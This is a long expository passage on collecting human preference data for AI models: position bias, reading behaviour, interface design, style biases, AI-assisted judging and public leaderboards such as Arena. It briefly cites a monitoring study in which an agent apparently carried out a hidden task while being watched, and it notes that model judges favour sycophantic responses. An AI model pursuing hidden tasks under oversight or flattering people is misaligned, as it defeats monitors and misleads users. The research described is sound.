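Here d is positive when A is in the favoured position and negative by the same amount when it isn't. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on position effects in AI judges, traces this kind of extension back to the 1970s. The extension works only if each system appears in both positions.

After people have judged pairs of responses, adding copies of those pairs in swapped order to the training data stops a model from learning that second responses tend to win, but it doesn't correct their judgments. If a participant chose a response only because it came second, the swapped copy still records it as the better one. Wang and colleagues added swapped copies to the training data of a model that reads both responses and explains which is better. Its RewardBench score was 88.1 with the copies and 86.8 without them.

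Other studies suggest that position has little effect on people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports only a slight imbalance, with the same two possible causes. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and AI judges on multilingual data, checked more directly by repeating a random 10% of comparisons with the responses swapped. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

That figure alone is consistent with a fairly large position effect, but such an effect is unlikely because the researchers also found no particular lean towards either option across all the comparisons. If participants had followed position in 10% of pairs, always towards the same side, that side would have won 55% of comparisons and the other 45%, which is twice the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference.

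de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, randomised which response appeared on the left in about 2,940 judgments and found no significant preference for either position (p = 0.593). If they tested the choices against an even split, the gap was about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval reaching to about 4.6. A gap of 5.1 points would therefore be surprising on their page, although choices by the same person aren't fully independent.

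Position thus seems to shift people's choices by a few points at most when they compare text. That is still enough to reverse a close result, and counterbalancing the order takes almost no effort.

### What people read before they choose

De Langis and colleagues mainly wanted to record how people read. Their page blurred all the text and revealed only the words under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed roughly what each participant had read. They recruited 300 people through Prolific to judge 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

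Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38.4%, the rejected response in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen response last. The researchers interpret this as a final check, but the extra attention could also have made the response seem better.

Participants re-read more often when they agreed with each other. They went back and forth between the two responses in about 18% of trials, and did so more often when they disagreed. They may have re-read because they were being careful, and gone back and forth because the choice was hard. These are only correlations, so making everyone re-read would not necessarily increase agreement.

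People often stopped reading before the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end of each. This saves time, since a response that starts badly seldom gets much better. But the training data record a preference between two complete responses. If a wedding toast is good until its last line, which names the wrong groom, a participant who stopped two sentences earlier may choose it, and the reward model then learns to give the whole toast a high score, including the mistake.

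In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert mentions a related problem called prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response has too much influence on people's preferences. This could happen, for example, if people skip the end.

Skimming didn't visibly make the judgments less reliable. Participants who agreed had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. The researchers didn't count words that the pointer passed over very quickly, so nobody was likely to reach 100%. However, participants could still agree if they had all skipped the same mistake, so the researchers couldn't detect such mistakes by measuring agreement.

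The researchers suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses. This makes sense if the developer wants to know which response is more accurate, but less sense if the goal is to learn which one ordinary users would pick, because they may also stop reading early.

Reading with a mouse pointer is also slower than normal reading, which may have encouraged people to stop. The skipping may be less common on an ordinary page. In a pilot study, 20 of 68 survey respondents mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, and seven disliked it because it slowed them down.

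### Scrolling, side-by-side display and separate screens

Participants are probably more likely to leave a response unfinished if it runs off the screen. Scrolling can also hide a response's length, because a fixed-height box looks much the same whether it holds 200 words or 800. If each response has its own scrolling box, a participant may read all of one but only the visible part of the other.

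The reading records don't show how much scrolling matters, because de Langis and colleagues did not vary how much text was visible. They also left out the longest tenth of the items. A designer could test the effect of scrolling by showing the same pairs in full to some participants and in scrolling boxes to others. Until then, showing the full text is the safer default, unless the product uses a small window.

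Placing the responses side by side lets participants compare them directly. If the responses appear one at a time, participants have to judge the second against their memory of the first. They may forget details or give more weight to the response they have just read. Phone screens are often too narrow for two columns, and stacking the responses vertically comes close to showing them one at a time.

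Some indirect evidence suggests that how responses are displayed matters. In Bansal and colleagues' study, choices between responses shown side by side often conflicted with ratings of the same responses shown one at a time, although the answer format also changed. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested separate screens for a different task, in which participants labelled about 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. One version showed all three options on a single screen, while others asked about hate speech and offensive language on separate screens.

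*Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis (Beck, 2025), reports that putting two questions about the same tweet on separate screens significantly changed the labels. But splitting a comparison page would separate two responses to the same question. To measure that effect, a designer would have to randomly assign participants to see the responses on one screen or two, keeping the responses and the question the same. A page that shows responses in sequence should at least let participants go back, since many re-read when they can.

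### Gradual appearance and response speed

Chatbots usually show an answer word by word as the model generates it. If one model is faster, participants may start reading its response first and choose before the other has finished. Randomising which side each response appears on doesn't fix this, because the faster model is just as fast on either side.

Speed may also change how good an answer seems. Lambert suggests that a very fast reply can make a model seem less intelligent. This is plausible, especially now that people are used to models that take time to reason, but he cites no experiment, and a slow reply could just as easily annoy people.

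The wait before the first word probably matters more than how fast the rest appears. In the mouse-tracking study, participants spent about a third of a second per word, or roughly 45 seconds on a 140-word response. A model that writes 20 words a second finishes it in 7 seconds. Even people who read much faster than those participants would rarely catch up with the model.

A developer who cares only about the text can wait until both responses are complete and show them together. A developer choosing a model for a product should include the real delays, because speed is part of what users get. Running both versions would show how much speed affects people's preferences. If a model wins 60% of comparisons when both responses appear at once and 52% with the real delays, its slowness lowers its score by about 0.33 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

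### A new page for comparing summaries

Changing several features of a page at once makes their effects hard to separate. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) compared an existing page at Google with a new one they had designed with its users. The new page had more readable text and let participants highlight words.

Six trained in-house participants used both pages. On the old page, they chose the best of five summaries of a web article. On the new one, they ranked as many of the best summaries as they wanted. They judged 500 documents on each page, with three judgments per document. Language models wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others.

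Participants agreed less about which summary was best on the new page than on the old one. The paper gives an average kappa of 0.59 for the old page and 0.46 for the new one. The kappas it lists for individual pairs of participants have slightly lower averages, 0.57 and 0.44, but the drop is the same. Participants also took longer on the new page.

This doesn't show that the new layout made people less consistent, because ranking several summaries is harder than choosing one and participants had used the old page for at least six months. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 judgments on the new page, so unfamiliarity probably caused some of the drop. Gooding and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of the layout from that of the task, and planned further experiments that would keep the task the same.

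The pilot also suggests that participants' stated opinions of a new page can be unreliable. All six said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may have felt they had to praise the tool. Records of what participants did were more informative. How often they changed their top choice was significantly related to how much they agreed, and the researchers interpret these changes as a sign of uncertainty. A designer can record these changes without asking participants to do anything extra.

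### Order across a session

Earlier items in a session can affect how people judge later ones. Beck describes a contrast effect, in which an item seems more different from the ones before it than it otherwise would. Participants in one experiment rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful tweet than when it followed a less hateful one.

One participant in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a similar effect in their own scoring. After several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. Each participant saw the texts in a different random order, and the researchers think this may explain some of the disagreement between them. Random order prevents the same text from always benefiting from coming after a weak one, but it can also make two people who would otherwise agree give different scores.

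Choices between two responses should be less affected by contrast with earlier responses than ratings are. A terrible toast may make the next two look better, but if it makes them look equally better, the choice between them stays the same. An earlier pair could also change what participants look for, though. Someone who has just caught a false date may check dates in the next ten pairs.

People's judgments can also drift as they get tired or more experienced. Beck reports that participants became less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was small and may differ for preferences, but drift can distort a comparison if the designer tests one system early and another late.

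Mixing the systems throughout a session prevents participants' fatigue from making one look worse than another. Suppose attentive participants would prefer either of two equally good systems to the baseline 73% of the time. If one is tested in the first half of the session, when 10% of choices are random clicks, it wins 70.7% of its comparisons. If the other is tested in the second half, when tired participants click at random 30% of the time, it wins only 66.1%.

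Beck recommends showing items in random order, but notes that this conflicts with active learning, which picks the next item based on how much the model being trained would learn from it. A compromise is to let the software choose a batch of items and then shuffle it separately for each participant.

### Why length, formatting and a confident tone win votes

A longer response can contain more useful information, but it can also seem thorough to someone who has read only half of it. A numbered list makes steps easier to follow, but it also makes a response look organised even if the steps are wrong. Language models can sound confident about anything, so a confident tone is weaker evidence of knowledge in their responses than in writing by people, who are often confident because they know the subject. Workers in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors when responses were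 assertive.

The same click can therefore record a real preference or a mistake. One person might choose a recipe with numbered steps because they like how easy the list is to follow while cooking. Another might choose it by mistake, because it looks well tested, and would reject it after learning that it leaves out the eggs.

When participants choose an output with a fault they missed, a designer can sometimes find out why by pointing out the fault and asking them to choose again. If they keep their choice, they probably like the output's style enough to put up with the fault. If many switch, the style probably misled them or kept them from noticing. Some will switch only because the question suggests that they should, so the designer should also ask about some pairs again without new information.

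The way the page displays formatting can also affect people's votes. Models often mark headings, bold text and lists with symbols such as asterisks and number signs, which the page has to convert into formatting. If it doesn't, participants see the symbols, and a carefully formatted response looks messy. A model that uses many lists might then lose votes that it would win in the finished product. Displaying responses the same way the product will solves this problem.

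### What happens when only the style changes

It is hard to tell from ordinary responses whether people like length itself, because longer responses usually also contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having a language model rewrite responses to change one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

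For each feature, they took 100 questions and had the model rewrite a response to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the exaggerated version to make it plainer. People and models compared the two rewritten versions, so that side effects of rewriting would matter less.

Three people judged each pair. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, and participants could declare a tie. The researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

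The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed on over 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for structure. The general-purpose models preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Across the five features, people were on average slightly put off by responses with more of a feature (average correlation with winning of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

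Structure was the main exception. People preferred structured responses about as often as the reward models did, and the link between structure and people's choices was stronger in these controlled pairs than in the reward models' training data. People therefore seem to like lists for their own sake, not only because better responses tend to contain them. But the recruitment text asked participants to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", which may have led them to give lists more weight than usual.

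The training data help explain the models' preferences. In 2,500 examples, the researchers found that when only one response was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Yet people favored jargon less in the controlled pairs. In ordinary responses, jargon may come with something people like, such as detail, and a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself.

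The disagreement rates reflect chance in people's votes as well as model error. If people had no preference between two versions and voted at random, even a perfect model would disagree with the majority about half the time. This matters most for sycophancy, where people chose each version about equally often. With 100 pairs per feature, each model's disagreement rate also has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

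Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them further. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and kept that response as the loser. They also included ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but not for every feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
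|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The reward models originally favoured structure and sycophancy no more than people did, so training against these features made the models favour them too little. A developer should therefore find out whether people like a feature before treating it as a bias.

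### Style control

Style control adjusts for features such as length and formatting after people have made their choices. The researchers behind Chatbot Arena published an analysis of this kind in 2024. An analyst adds the difference in style between the two responses to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w × x))

If the feature is length, x could be how many hundreds of words longer A's response is, and w is how much each extra hundred words counts in A's favor. The analyst finds the values of a, b and w that best fit all the recorded choices, then ranks the systems by a and b alone. Other features, such as the number of headings or lists, each get their own x and w.

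Suppose A beats B 65% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.62. A's responses are typically 100 words longer, which adds an estimated 0.30 to A's score. The adjusted difference is 0.32, so A would be expected to win only 58% of comparisons with B if their responses were equally long.

To estimate w, the analyst needs comparisons in which the difference in length varies. If A's responses were always exactly 100 words longer, the analyst couldn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. The same problem arises with position when one system always appears on the left.

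The larger problem is that the regression shows only that longer responses win more often, not why. If half of the 0.30 came from useful details that needed the extra words, A's score difference should be 0.47 and its win rate about 61.5%, but style control removes the whole 0.30. It also doesn't correct for the effects of features the analyst didn't measure, such as a confident tone, which is harder to count than length or lists.

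The adjusted win rate is therefore a prediction about responses nobody has seen. A developer can test it by instructing A to write responses as short as B's and having people compare the two again. If A now wins 58% of the time, the adjustment was about right for these two systems. If A wins much less often, the shorter responses probably lack something people valued in the longer ones.

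## Adding information and tools that help participants judge

A clear layout doesn't help a participant who stops reading early or can't tell whether a response is true. Participants in De Langis and colleagues' study often skipped the ends of responses, and workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed many factual errors. To compare two long wedding toasts, a participant has to remember the first while reading the second and work out which parts correspond. With two explanations of a tax rule, they may read every word and still not know which is right.

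| What the page adds | What it helps with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A list of separate claims | Finding differences between long responses | Tone and the flow of an argument disappear |
| Highlighted passages | Finding the important parts | Participants may ignore everything else |
| Source documents | Checking facts | The source may be wrong or out of date |
| A request for reasons | Slowing down hasty choices | Participants may pick what is easiest to justify |
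| A score or verdict | Deciding when unsure | Participants may copy it |

### Splitting responses into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface for comparing long responses. GPT-4 breaks each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, it splits a sentence about an actor's career into four claims: he has acting roles, has written two short films, has directed two short films, and is developing his first feature. The researchers tell GPT-4 to use only words from the original, though it occasionally adds or changes some.

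Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the page shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines with keywords connect similar claims in the two responses. When participants point at a claim, the page highlights the matching claims in the other response. Participants open this view with a "decompose" button, and the full responses stay on the screen.

The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific. Each judged which response was more helpful in five pairs with the new interface and five on a plain page in the same visual style, in counterbalanced order. They were right 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% on the plain page (p = 0.03). The new interface took 18 seconds longer per pair on average.

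A choice counted as "right" if it matched the one recorded in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with the workers who made the recorded choices, so matching those choices more often doesn't necessarily mean judging better. The study also used only ten pairs, so the whole gain could have come from one pair on which accuracy rose by 47 points. The study's researchers had removed conversations that required special knowledge, including a question about how a rock turns into a crystal, so the result is weak evidence about technical responses.

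If the accuracy gain holds for other pairs, it justifies the extra 18 seconds per judgment. Showing that one response beats an even split takes about 146 judgments at 61.6% accuracy and 74 at 66.3%, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for baselines. The interface would save time overall if an unaided judgment takes more than about 19 seconds, as reading two long responses usually does.

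The gain rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues left out participants who were completely certain. But participants rated their certainty after using the interfaces, so the interfaces may have affected who was left out.

Judging claim by claim also did better in a simulation, especially when the simulated participants chose more randomly. A language model scored each response either as a whole or claim by claim. The paper describes the claim-by-claim score as an average, but its formula adds up the claims' scores, which would by itself make choices less random. If two responses score 0.7 and 0.6 as wholes, they differ by 0.1. If each has ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 7 and 6, a difference of 1. At one of the noisier settings, the higher-scoring response would then be chosen 88% of the time instead of 55%, even though the underlying scores are the same.

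In a further test, 36 people used the full interface, a version without the connecting lines and a version without the grey shading. They rated the full version most useful, at 4.31 out of 5, against 3.94 without lines and 3.81 without shading. Accuracy works out to 72, 71 and 68 correct answers out of 108, too close to show that either feature improves judgment.

Splitting a response into claims can also remove what makes it good. For example, a joke about a caravan that builds over three sentences of a toast is no longer funny when it is split into three separate facts. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims and never read the text as a whole. Shi and colleagues accept that the interface doesn't suit judgments of coherence, tone or style.

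### Highlighting passages and giving reasons

Participants can also do the highlighting themselves. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, used this to collect more information from each comparison. The responses answered demanding questions about a source document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. For each pair, participants went through these steps:

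1. They read the question, thought about what a good response would contain, and skimmed the source document.
2. They read both responses, marking passages they liked in green and passages they disliked in red. They could mark the same words both ways.
3. After each mark, they ticked reasons in a pop-up window, such as that the passage was too wordy or misrepresented its source. They could also write their own.
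4. They gave reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole.
5. They chose the better response and wrote down why, calling a tie only in exceptional cases.

The list of reasons came from a pilot study in which three people explained their marks in their own words. The researchers grouped these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one.

Four new participants then marked 277 responses, averaging 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response. When all four judged the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which response was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues don't count the differing marks as disagreement, because participants didn't have to mark every fault, so a developer can't assume that they approved of an unmarked passage.

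The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a plain choice. The researchers suggest that marking what is wrong with each response adds little work because people comparing long responses already have to work that out. But 36 extra seconds is surprisingly short for ticking about 40 reasons per pair, so a developer should time the procedure on a few people before budgeting for it.

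#### Training on the marked passages

The researchers gave the marks and reasons to Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had written the responses. It rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and produced a complete new version at each step, so a response with five disliked passages had five new versions. The researchers paired each version with the one before it and labeled the newer one as better, which gave them 1,303 training pairs.

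They then trained copies of the model on different sets of pairs, without a separate reward model. Four people compared the results on 40 new questions, making 263 comparisons in all.

| Pairs used for training | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Two original responses, ranked by a participant | 1465 |
| The original and a version with one passage rewritten | 1525 |
| The original and the fully rewritten version | 1612 |
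| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

The model trained on every step scored 169 Elo points higher than the one trained on ordinary choices, equivalent to winning 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or about 51% to 81%, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny. Training on every step was not significantly better than training on only the fully rewritten version.

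These results don't show how much the participants' marks contributed. The model might have improved its responses just by rewriting them, and the researchers had not yet tried having a model find the faults itself. They also acknowledged that some intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before them, because a half-finished rewrite can be inconsistent.

#### What asking for reasons does to the choice

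A developer can learn more from participants' reasons than from their clicks alone, such as whether someone preferred a toast because it was funny or because it was short. But asking for reasons may change which toast participants choose. Someone who has to justify a choice may reject the toast that made them laugh in favour of one with a clear structure, which is easier to defend.

The order of the questions also matters. In CH-Wang and colleagues' procedure, people had usually marked about nine disliked passages before choosing, so they may have picked the response with fewer faults over the one they enjoyed more. To learn what ordinary users would pick, a developer should record the choice first and ask for reasons afterwards. The developer should ask about only a few randomly chosen pairs, so that participants don't prepare a justification every time.

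### Source documents and an analysis of the request

Reasons don't help much when participants lack the facts. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a page that gives these facts to experts judging answers for the AI search on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. The page shows them the user's query, the candidate answers, the notes that the search retrieved, and an analysis of what the user wants, written by the model in training.

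Participants first score each answer separately on basic requirements, such as factual accuracy, safety and format. They then compare the answers side by side and rank them.

The notes save participants from searching for facts, but an answer can match its sources and still be useless. In January 2026, a user asked when they could listen to a certain song for free. An earlier version of the model recommended a radio premiere from August 2025 and cited notes about it. A participant who checked only whether the notes supported the answer would have approved it. Showing the dates of the query and the notes would make this mistake easier to catch.

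The analysis of the user's request is riskier, because it can contain the same mistake as the answer. Another user asked which gate to use for Baixi, a scenic area on Changbai Mountain, and the earlier model gave directions to a different entrance. If an analysis on the page had made the same mistake, a participant who didn't know the mountain could easily have thought the answer was right.

Wu and colleagues use two groups to guard against participants trusting the model too much. The blind group sees only the query and the answer, while the assisted group also sees the automatic scoring system's reasoning and the evidence it cites. When the groups' scores conflict, senior experts decide. This is a good safeguard because it flags cases where the assistance may have changed people's scores, but it misses mistakes that both groups make.

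The finished scoring system agreed with experts' overall preferences on about 86% of pairs, compared with 71% and 72% for two other methods. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show whether seeing the analysis made participants more accurate.

### When the help becomes the answer

Scores are especially easy to copy. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers compared pairs of short animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each animation had its return, the total points it had earned, displayed above it. The researchers asked volunteers to avoid ties and offered the return as a tiebreaker when they were unsure.

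The paper shows a pair of animations with different returns and reports that most of the volunteers preferred the lower-return one in comparisons of this kind, even though they could see the returns. Cao and colleagues explain that a movement can earn many points and still look clumsy or indirect. But there were only five volunteers, and no group judged the animations without numbers, so it's impossible to tell how often the return changed a choice. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' grid experiment, people followed displayed numbers much more than these volunteers did.

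A score affects the data even if participants use it only as a tiebreaker. When they have no preference, they choose by the score, so those answers reflect only the formula behind it. It would be better to hide the score until a participant clicks "can't tell", and to record that click along with the final choice.

An AI's verdict can have a stronger effect, particularly when explained. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated sentences with an AI's help. When they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong. Showing them two AI outputs with opposing verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

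Help can also steer people through which considerations it presents. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a comparison in which all three people without help chose the correct response. Others received smaller questions written and answered by an AI, such as which response was more empathetic. Every answer favoured the same response with 100% confidence. The researchers chose this example of help changing people's judgments from the items with the largest effects, so it isn't typical.

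In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) suggests that language models could summarise long outputs and mark possible problems for participants. This could make the outputs much easier to judge, but participants may assume that unmarked parts are fine.

### Testing whether participants judge or defer

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that help improved participants' judgment. If an AI is right on 90% of pairs, participants who copy it will also be right on 90%, and the developer could have used the AI's answers without asking them.

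To separate better judgment from deference, a developer can use pairs with known answers and deliberately give wrong help on some of them. Suppose participants receive a fact sheet about the couple, and one of two otherwise similar toasts names the wrong groom. Correct help points out the wrong name. Wrong help claims that there is a mistake in the other toast. A comparison group judges the same pairs without help. The results for two kinds of help might look like this (the numbers are invented):

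| | Claim list | AI verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy with correct help | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy with wrong help | 68% | 40% |
| Overall, if the help is right 90% of the time | 83% | 85% |
| Overall, if the help is right 70% of the time | 80% | 75% |

The claim list helps people judge, because they gain a lot when it is right and lose little when it is wrong. When people see the verdict, they mostly defer to it. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy on easy pairs would choose the verdict and get worse data on harder pairs, where the AI makes more mistakes and human judgment matters most.

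*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar comparison that used an AI's own mistakes. On 122 low-confidence items, showing people the AI's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People weren't good at telling when to use the help. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

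With deliberate mistakes, the developer can randomly choose which pairs get wrong help, but participants may spot these mistakes more easily than an AI's real ones. Real mistakes tend to occur on harder pairs, where participants would be less accurate even without help. It is therefore best to test both kinds, and always to compare the results with unaided judgments of the same pairs.

Wrong help should also be about as common in the test as in normal use, since participants who see it on half the pairs will soon learn to ignore it. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 70% to 55% takes about 160 judgments with wrong help and 160 with no help. If the help is wrong on 10% of pairs, the developer needs about 1,600 judgments with help to get 160 with wrong help. Participants should know in advance that the help may be wrong, and the developer should keep the test pairs out of the training data.

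The ground-truth labels need checking as well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a transcript on which people seemed to have trusted an AI too much when it called an agent's behaviour suspicious. When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had done what the AI described. The label apparently recorded whether the agent had succeeded at a hidden task, rather than whether it had behaved suspiciously.

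Matters of taste have no correct answer, but a developer can test whether a score sways participants by assigning it at random, as with a "new version" label. If participants choose the toast with the higher score much more than half the time, the developer should hide the score until after they have chosen.

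## Collecting preferences in public arenas and live products

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the participants, what they judged and what they were taught beforehand. On a public comparison site, anyone can type a request, read two answers and vote without any onboarding. Chat products also collect preferences from people who are using them to get something done.

Users of public arenas and live products judge answers to their own requests. Unlike a paid participant, a best man who asks for a toast about his brother knows which of two versions sounds like his brother. In Numaya and colleagues' study, outsiders were poor judges of how much a user had liked a conversation, even after reading all of it. Volunteers also make it affordable to collect the thousands of votes needed to tell closely matched models apart.

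In exchange, the developer loses control over who votes, what they ask and how carefully they read. Collecting more votes doesn't fix this. Suppose programmers cast 80% of the votes on a site and choose model A over model B 60% of the time, while everyone else chooses A 40% of the time. A wins 56% of the votes, and with a million votes the margin of error is only 0.1 percentage points. But if only 20% of a product's users are programmers, A would win 44% of comparisons among its users.

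People also often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not be able to tell whether a response is right.

### A vote on Arena

The best-known comparison site is Arena. Researchers at Berkeley launched it as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later called it LMArena and then turned it into a company. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated in September 2026, describes a vote:

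1. The user types a prompt into a box.
2. The page shows responses from two models without naming them.
3. The user votes, or sends a follow-up prompt to the same two models first.
4. After the vote, the page reveals both names. If the user keeps chatting, Arena picks new models for the next response.

The original version, described in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), already revealed the names only after the vote.

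LMArena users can choose either response, call a tie or reject both. In a post introducing the site, LMArena wrote that nobody has to vote if they are unsure. This probably removes some random clicks, but it also makes the votes over-represent prompts where one response was clearly better. The analysis can also obscure rejections. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of 128,287 published comparisons, a rejected response gets 0, the same score as one that lost.

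The same prompt almost never appears with more than one pair of models in those data, so researchers can't check how often voters agree by comparing their votes on the same item, as they can in a study with a fixed set of pairs.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Arena also lets users choose the two models themselves, but it uses those votes only for research. Hiding the names doesn't fully hide the models, though. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) worked out who had made unreleased models on the site by asking the models. A voter who wants a particular company to win could try the same thing. Singh and colleagues also cite research in which attackers identified models from their responses and voted for a chosen one at low cost. They credit Arena with defences including bot detection and a limit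 on votes from each internet address.

The prompts depend on who visits the site. Singh and colleagues think the voters are disproportionately software developers, and they repeat an observation that, in 33,000 published conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Users may also ask for things a model can't do. In September 2025, after a popular image generator attracted new visitors, people asked for pictures from models that could only write. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site used a language model to filter these requests out of one ranking. In an ordinary study, the researchers would have chosen suitable prompts beforehand.

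### How compar:IA differs

The French government runs a site, compar:IA, to collect preference data in French and teach the public about language models. The site collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). About 89% of the data was in French. The first version of the site used Chatbot Arena's code, so the two procedures are similar.

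| Design choice | Arena | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's own | The user's own, or one of the site's suggestions |
| Model names | Hidden until the vote | Hidden until the user gives feedback |
| Feedback | A vote for either response, a tie or a rejection of both | A vote on the whole conversation, reactions to single messages, or both |
| After the vote | The models' names | Names, descriptions and estimated energy use |
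| If the chat continues | Same models until the vote, then new ones | Same models, with a vote on the conversation |

Users of compar:IA can start without an account once they tick a box to allow reuse of their data. Suggested prompts help people who can't think of anything to ask, but they account for fewer than 6% of queries, so users write nearly all the prompts themselves.

If a model gives three good answers and then a terrible one, a vote against it doesn't show which answer was at fault, but a reaction to a single message can. Neither Arena's instructions nor Termignon and colleagues' account of a vote includes a follow-up question about the reasons for it, so the operators of both sites have to infer those reasons from the text.

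Showing energy use only after the vote is sensible, because showing it earlier would encourage some people to choose the smaller model regardless of what it wrote. It could still influence the next vote, because the estimate rises with the length of the response and a user who learns this may start to prefer short answers.

#### The biases its designers list

Termignon and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of their data, although they list the biases without measuring them.

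The first group of biases comes from who votes. Voters choose to take part, and they are probably more interested in AI than most people. The site doesn't collect their age, occupation or education, which protects privacy but prevents analysts from correcting for an unusual mix of voters. That mix may change quickly. A national digital-skills platform has added compar:IA to its lessons, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it there in 2026. A model could rise in the ranking simply because more students were voting.

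Other biases affect what people ask, so the conversations a public site collects only partly reflect "real needs". Visitors may ask short test questions instead of doing real work, and publicity for the site may encourage them to ask about French culture. People also tend not to submit confidential work, because the site may publish any conversation. The team warns against using the leaderboard to choose a model for professional tasks such as law or healthcare.

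Voters may also judge responses by the wrong qualities. Termignon and colleagues suspect people favour responses that are long, confident, chatty or full of emojis, and that some vote without reading both. They also cite research on flattery and on the influence of a response's opening words. A model's speed may affect votes, even though the page waits until both responses are ready. Choosing between two responses can also hide a fault they share, such as a missing safety warning.

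Finally, the models may not have been compared on equal terms. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, at first ran without the hidden instructions that companies usually give their own models. Some hosting services may also have run compressed versions, which can be less capable. In such cases, voters were comparing one particular setup of an open-weight model with another company's finished product. The team has since made its policy on hidden instructions more consistent, but the older votes remain in the data.

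### The dispute over private testing

Companies want to top Arena's leaderboard, so they have a reason to use its rules to their advantage. Singh and colleagues combined data from several sources, covering about two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized Chatbot Arena because some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The paper counted 27 private Meta models on the main site before the release of Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but found none from academic laboratories. These counts are based on the models' responses when asked who made them, so some may be wrong.

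A company can gain from this in two ways. It may pick a version that voters really do prefer, or it may pick one that was lucky. The second happens even if all the versions are identical, because every score contains random error. The table shows the average effect of luck, assuming independent, normally distributed errors:

| Identical versions tested | Gain if the standard error is 5 Elo points | Gain if it is 10 |
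|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. With intervals of that width, a gap of at least 17 points should occur about a quarter of the time. But a company exploits this noise when it keeps the higher score.

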